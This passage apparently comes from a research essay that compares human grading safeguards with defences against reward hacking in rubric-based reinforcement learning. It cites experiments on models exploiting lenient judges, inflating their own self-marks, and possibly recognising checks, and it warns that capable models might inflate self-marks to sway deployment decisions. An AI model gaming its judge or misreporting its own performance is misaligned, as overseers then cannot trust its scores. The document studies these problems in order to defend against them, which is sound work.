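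Random re-marking also needs a penalty. Suppose a cheap judge gives a convincing wrong answer 1 and an honest admission of failure 0, and a stronger judge re-marks a random 10% of answers. If the stronger judge only corrects the mark to 0, the wrong answer still earns 0.9 on average, and training still favours it. If the stronger judge replaces the mark with −10, the wrong answer earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 on average, and the admission of failure does better. If the stronger judge costs twenty times as much as the cheap one, re-marking a tenth of the answers would triple the marking bill, whereas re-marking everything would multiply it by 21. The same arithmetic applies to a teacher who weighs the risk of getting caught, but a model would have to incur the penalty often enough in training to learn from it. A heavy penalty would also punish good answers whenever the stronger judge made a mistake.

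The closest experiment varied the criteria instead of re-marking the answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria in each rubric at every training step. Answers to the same question were marked on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison was fair. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and every 20 steps a stronger judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked answers to separate questions.

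Late in training on science questions, the largest model's average score from Claude was 50.4 with full rubrics and 57.4 with half the criteria left out each time, which was the biggest gain. On medical questions, leaving out half the criteria raised the score from 28.2 to 30.1, and for the smallest model it made no difference.

Ignoring criteria at random leaves the average reward for a shortcut unchanged, apart from a change of scale that the training method cancels out, so it probably doesn't work by deterrence. It does make the reward erratic, and Yang and colleagues suspect that this keeps the model from relying on any one criterion, though they call this an intuition and not an established mechanism. A pupil who knows that only half the questions will count has to revise everything, but the model never learns that rule and is only trained on rewards that no single shortcut earns every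 time.

### A common yardstick

Claude's marks in that experiment served the same purpose as the national test, NAEP, does for American states. In the medical run with full rubrics, the score given by GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell. Claude is stricter, so the size of the gap proves little, but a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues therefore look only at whether the two scores diverge, much as officials compare changes in a state's pass rate with changes in its NAEP scores.

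The measure used to test the safeguard also turned out to be more useful than the safeguard. On science questions, Claude, grading with full rubrics, gave the largest model 67.5 at around step 200 but about 46 by step 600. A developer who stopped training at the peak would have had a model that scored ten points higher than the late-training average of the model with random criteria. The peak is the best of about 30 measurements, so luck inflates it a little, but not by ten points.

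Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same pattern on HealthBench, a benchmark that neither judge had scored for reward during training. The score of the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the score of the model trained with the stronger judge improved until the end of training.

They also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric, which nobody can do with a student. In all four of their runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the score from the three leading models.

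NAEP works because no school gains by raising its scores. A measure of AI systems keeps this property only while developers leave it out of the training reward. Using the measure to decide when to stop a training run creates slight pressure to optimise for it. Using it to pick the best of several hundred runs would create much more, and would favour models that happen to score well with that particular judge. This last point is an inference, but in any field, picking the best of many noisy results overstates how good that result is.

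### Paying for an honest forecast

Weitzman's scheme needs a manager who knows roughly what she will produce and wants to earn more. Developers can apply it to a model that forecasts its own results. Suppose the model writes a program and states how many of 100 hidden tests the program will pass. As with Weitzman's manager, its reward would be highest if it stated the number it expects, and writing a better program would still increase the reward.

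The scheme should suit models better than managers in two respects. Risk-averse people announce lower targets than they expect to reach, while a training algorithm that raises the average reward has no built-in aversion to risk. The ratchet effect also shouldn't arise, as long as training depends only on current rewards. *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment* already rewards a model for predicting how much its results will vary, so such rewards are at least practical.

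The scheme requires somebody to run the hidden tests. If every task had them, developers could reward the results directly, so the scheme is useful only if a model that learns to forecast honestly on checked tasks also does so on unchecked ones. Lyu and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging, since training on a limited number of verified subtasks improved the rubrics the model wrote for others in the same game. Extending this from one game to tasks that no one can check is a much larger step, and the case for it is based on inference.

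### Keeping self-marks out of the reward

Google keeps OKR grades out of pay so that people will set ambitious goals, and relies on them to care about the goals anyway. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a similar separation between self-grades and rewards in AI. They trained two small models on three tasks: doing simple sums, judging whether a film review was positive, and summarising a news article in one sentence. In one condition, the model's mark for its own work was its reward. In another, the model still marked its own work, but its reward came from an outside measure.

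When self-marks on summaries were the reward, they exceeded the outside measure by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they didn't count, the gap was about 0.55. On the other two tasks, where the answer is plainly right or wrong, taking the self-mark out of the reward removed nearly all of the inflation.

The remaining 0.55 probably overstates how leniently the models marked themselves. The outside measure was ROUGE, which counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores low. But nothing in this condition rewarded accurate self-marks either. Even without an incentive to inflate its marks, a model needs feedback to learn to mark correctly. The design by Lyu and colleagues removes the incentive and supplies the feedback. The rubric writer gains nothing by raising every copy's score together, and earns most when verified successes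 score clearly above failures.

OKRs rely partly on people pursuing goals that don't affect their pay, which they may do because missing a goal bothers them. That motivation doesn't carry over to AI models. Training gives a model no comparable reason to pursue a self-set goal that earns no reward, unless doing so also improves a result that is rewarded. The goal can still be useful as a plan or a forecast. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their own marks to influence whether people trust or deploy them, even when no reward depends on those marks. The two small models they tested showed no sign of this.

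### What is easier with AI systems

One advantage a developer has over a school or an employer is complete records. Every rubric, answer and mark is on file, which let Mahmoud and colleagues sort 53,447 wrongly passed criteria by type of mistake. An employer usually has only a form and a supervisor's memory of the year.

Re-marking is also cheap and easy to repeat. The three leading models marked answers to the same 300 questions in each subject at every checkpoint, while schools in Italy saw an examiner once in several years. Lyu and colleagues could restart a subtask several times from the same position, which isn't possible with a pupil, who would remember the question.

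The greatest advantage with AI systems is that developers can run controlled trials of the safeguards, starting from identical copies of a model, changing one thing and comparing the results. The comparisons of Spanish courses, call centres and police departments in earlier sections could not be controlled in this way. Researchers can also bias the marker on purpose, which an education department could not secretly do with its teachers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that plants known biases in a judge to study how a model learns to exploit them during training.

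Most of the trials described here used small models, and some report only one run per condition, so chance differences between runs can be mistaken for effects. Small models that can't recognise a test are also a poor guide to how large models that can will behave.

### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | What it relied on in people | Does an AI system have this? | Evidence for the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
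| Feedback against a true standard | Learning from a comparison with better judgement | Yes, where someone can verify outcomes | Good but narrow: Lyu and colleagues, one small model and two games |
| Expected checking | Embarrassment, reputation, fear of being caught | Not from training, and it may recognise the check | Inference |
| Separate marker | No stake in the result, and different blind spots | No stake, but many shared blind spots | Good: Mahmoud and colleagues on stronger judges, Kohli on shared errors |
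| Random re-marking | Weighing the risk of a penalty | Only if penalties occur in training | Indirect: Yang and colleagues varied the criteria, without penalties |
| Common yardstick | Nobody gains by inflating it | Yes, while it stays out of the reward | Good: it exposed inflation in both Yang and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues |
| Truth-inducing reward | Knowing one's likely output and wanting more pay | Yes in principle, where someone measures the output | Inference |
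| Self-set goals and marks kept out of the reward | Caring about a goal that earns nothing | No, but the incentive to inflate also goes | Fair: Africa and Ting, self-marks only, two small models |
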